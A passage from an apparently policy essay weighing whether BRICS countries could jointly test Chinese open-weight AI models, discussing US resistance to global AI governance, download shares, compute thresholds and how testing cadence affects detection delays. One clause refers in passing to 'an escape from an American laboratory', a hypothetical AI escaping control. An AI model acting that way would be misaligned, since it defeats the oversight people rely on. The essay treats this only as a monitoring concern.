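A forum that included everyone would be better in principle, and the G20 has the United States, China, India, Brazil and Russia among its members. But Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports, and the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the United States and China disagreeing about this at Shenzhen. Washington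 might still accept a joint measurement, because that isn't regulation, but it would probably prefer to arrange one directly with Beijing.

Defenders of a BRICS programme reply that Chinese open-weight models are worth testing whether or not anyone tests the American ones. Data on use support them. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a crude measure, since one automated system can download the same file thousands of times. But Brookings also expects cheap Chinese models to remain important in many markets, and the suspension of Anthropic's models in June gave buyers another reason to want open-weight models, which nobody can switch off.

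Rules aimed at the most powerful systems will miss many of these models. GCSP describes a rough consensus on scrutinising models whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate that number is to multiply the parameters in use by the tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, a popular Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, but a model this size is large enough to help a criminal write phishing messages.

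Open models also tend to catch up with closed ones, and Tran cites an estimate that they trail by five to twelve months. A danger that American testers find in a closed model this year may therefore appear next year in an open model, which no one can recall. Indian and Chinese testers could use published American findings as a checklist. If they tested once a year, they would catch a new danger 5 to 24 months after it first appeared in a closed model, because an open version released just after one round would go untested for almost a year. That is slow, but two smaller rounds a year would cut the longest delay to 18 months.

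The absence of the United States is therefore a very strong objection to using BRICS to oversee the most capable models, or to expecting early news of an escape from an American laboratory. It is a much weaker objection to a shared test of models that Indian companies already run. But this holds only if Chinese companies continue to publish their models' weights. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. If others did the same with their best models, Indian testers would again need the developer's permission, and Beijing could decide whether they got it.
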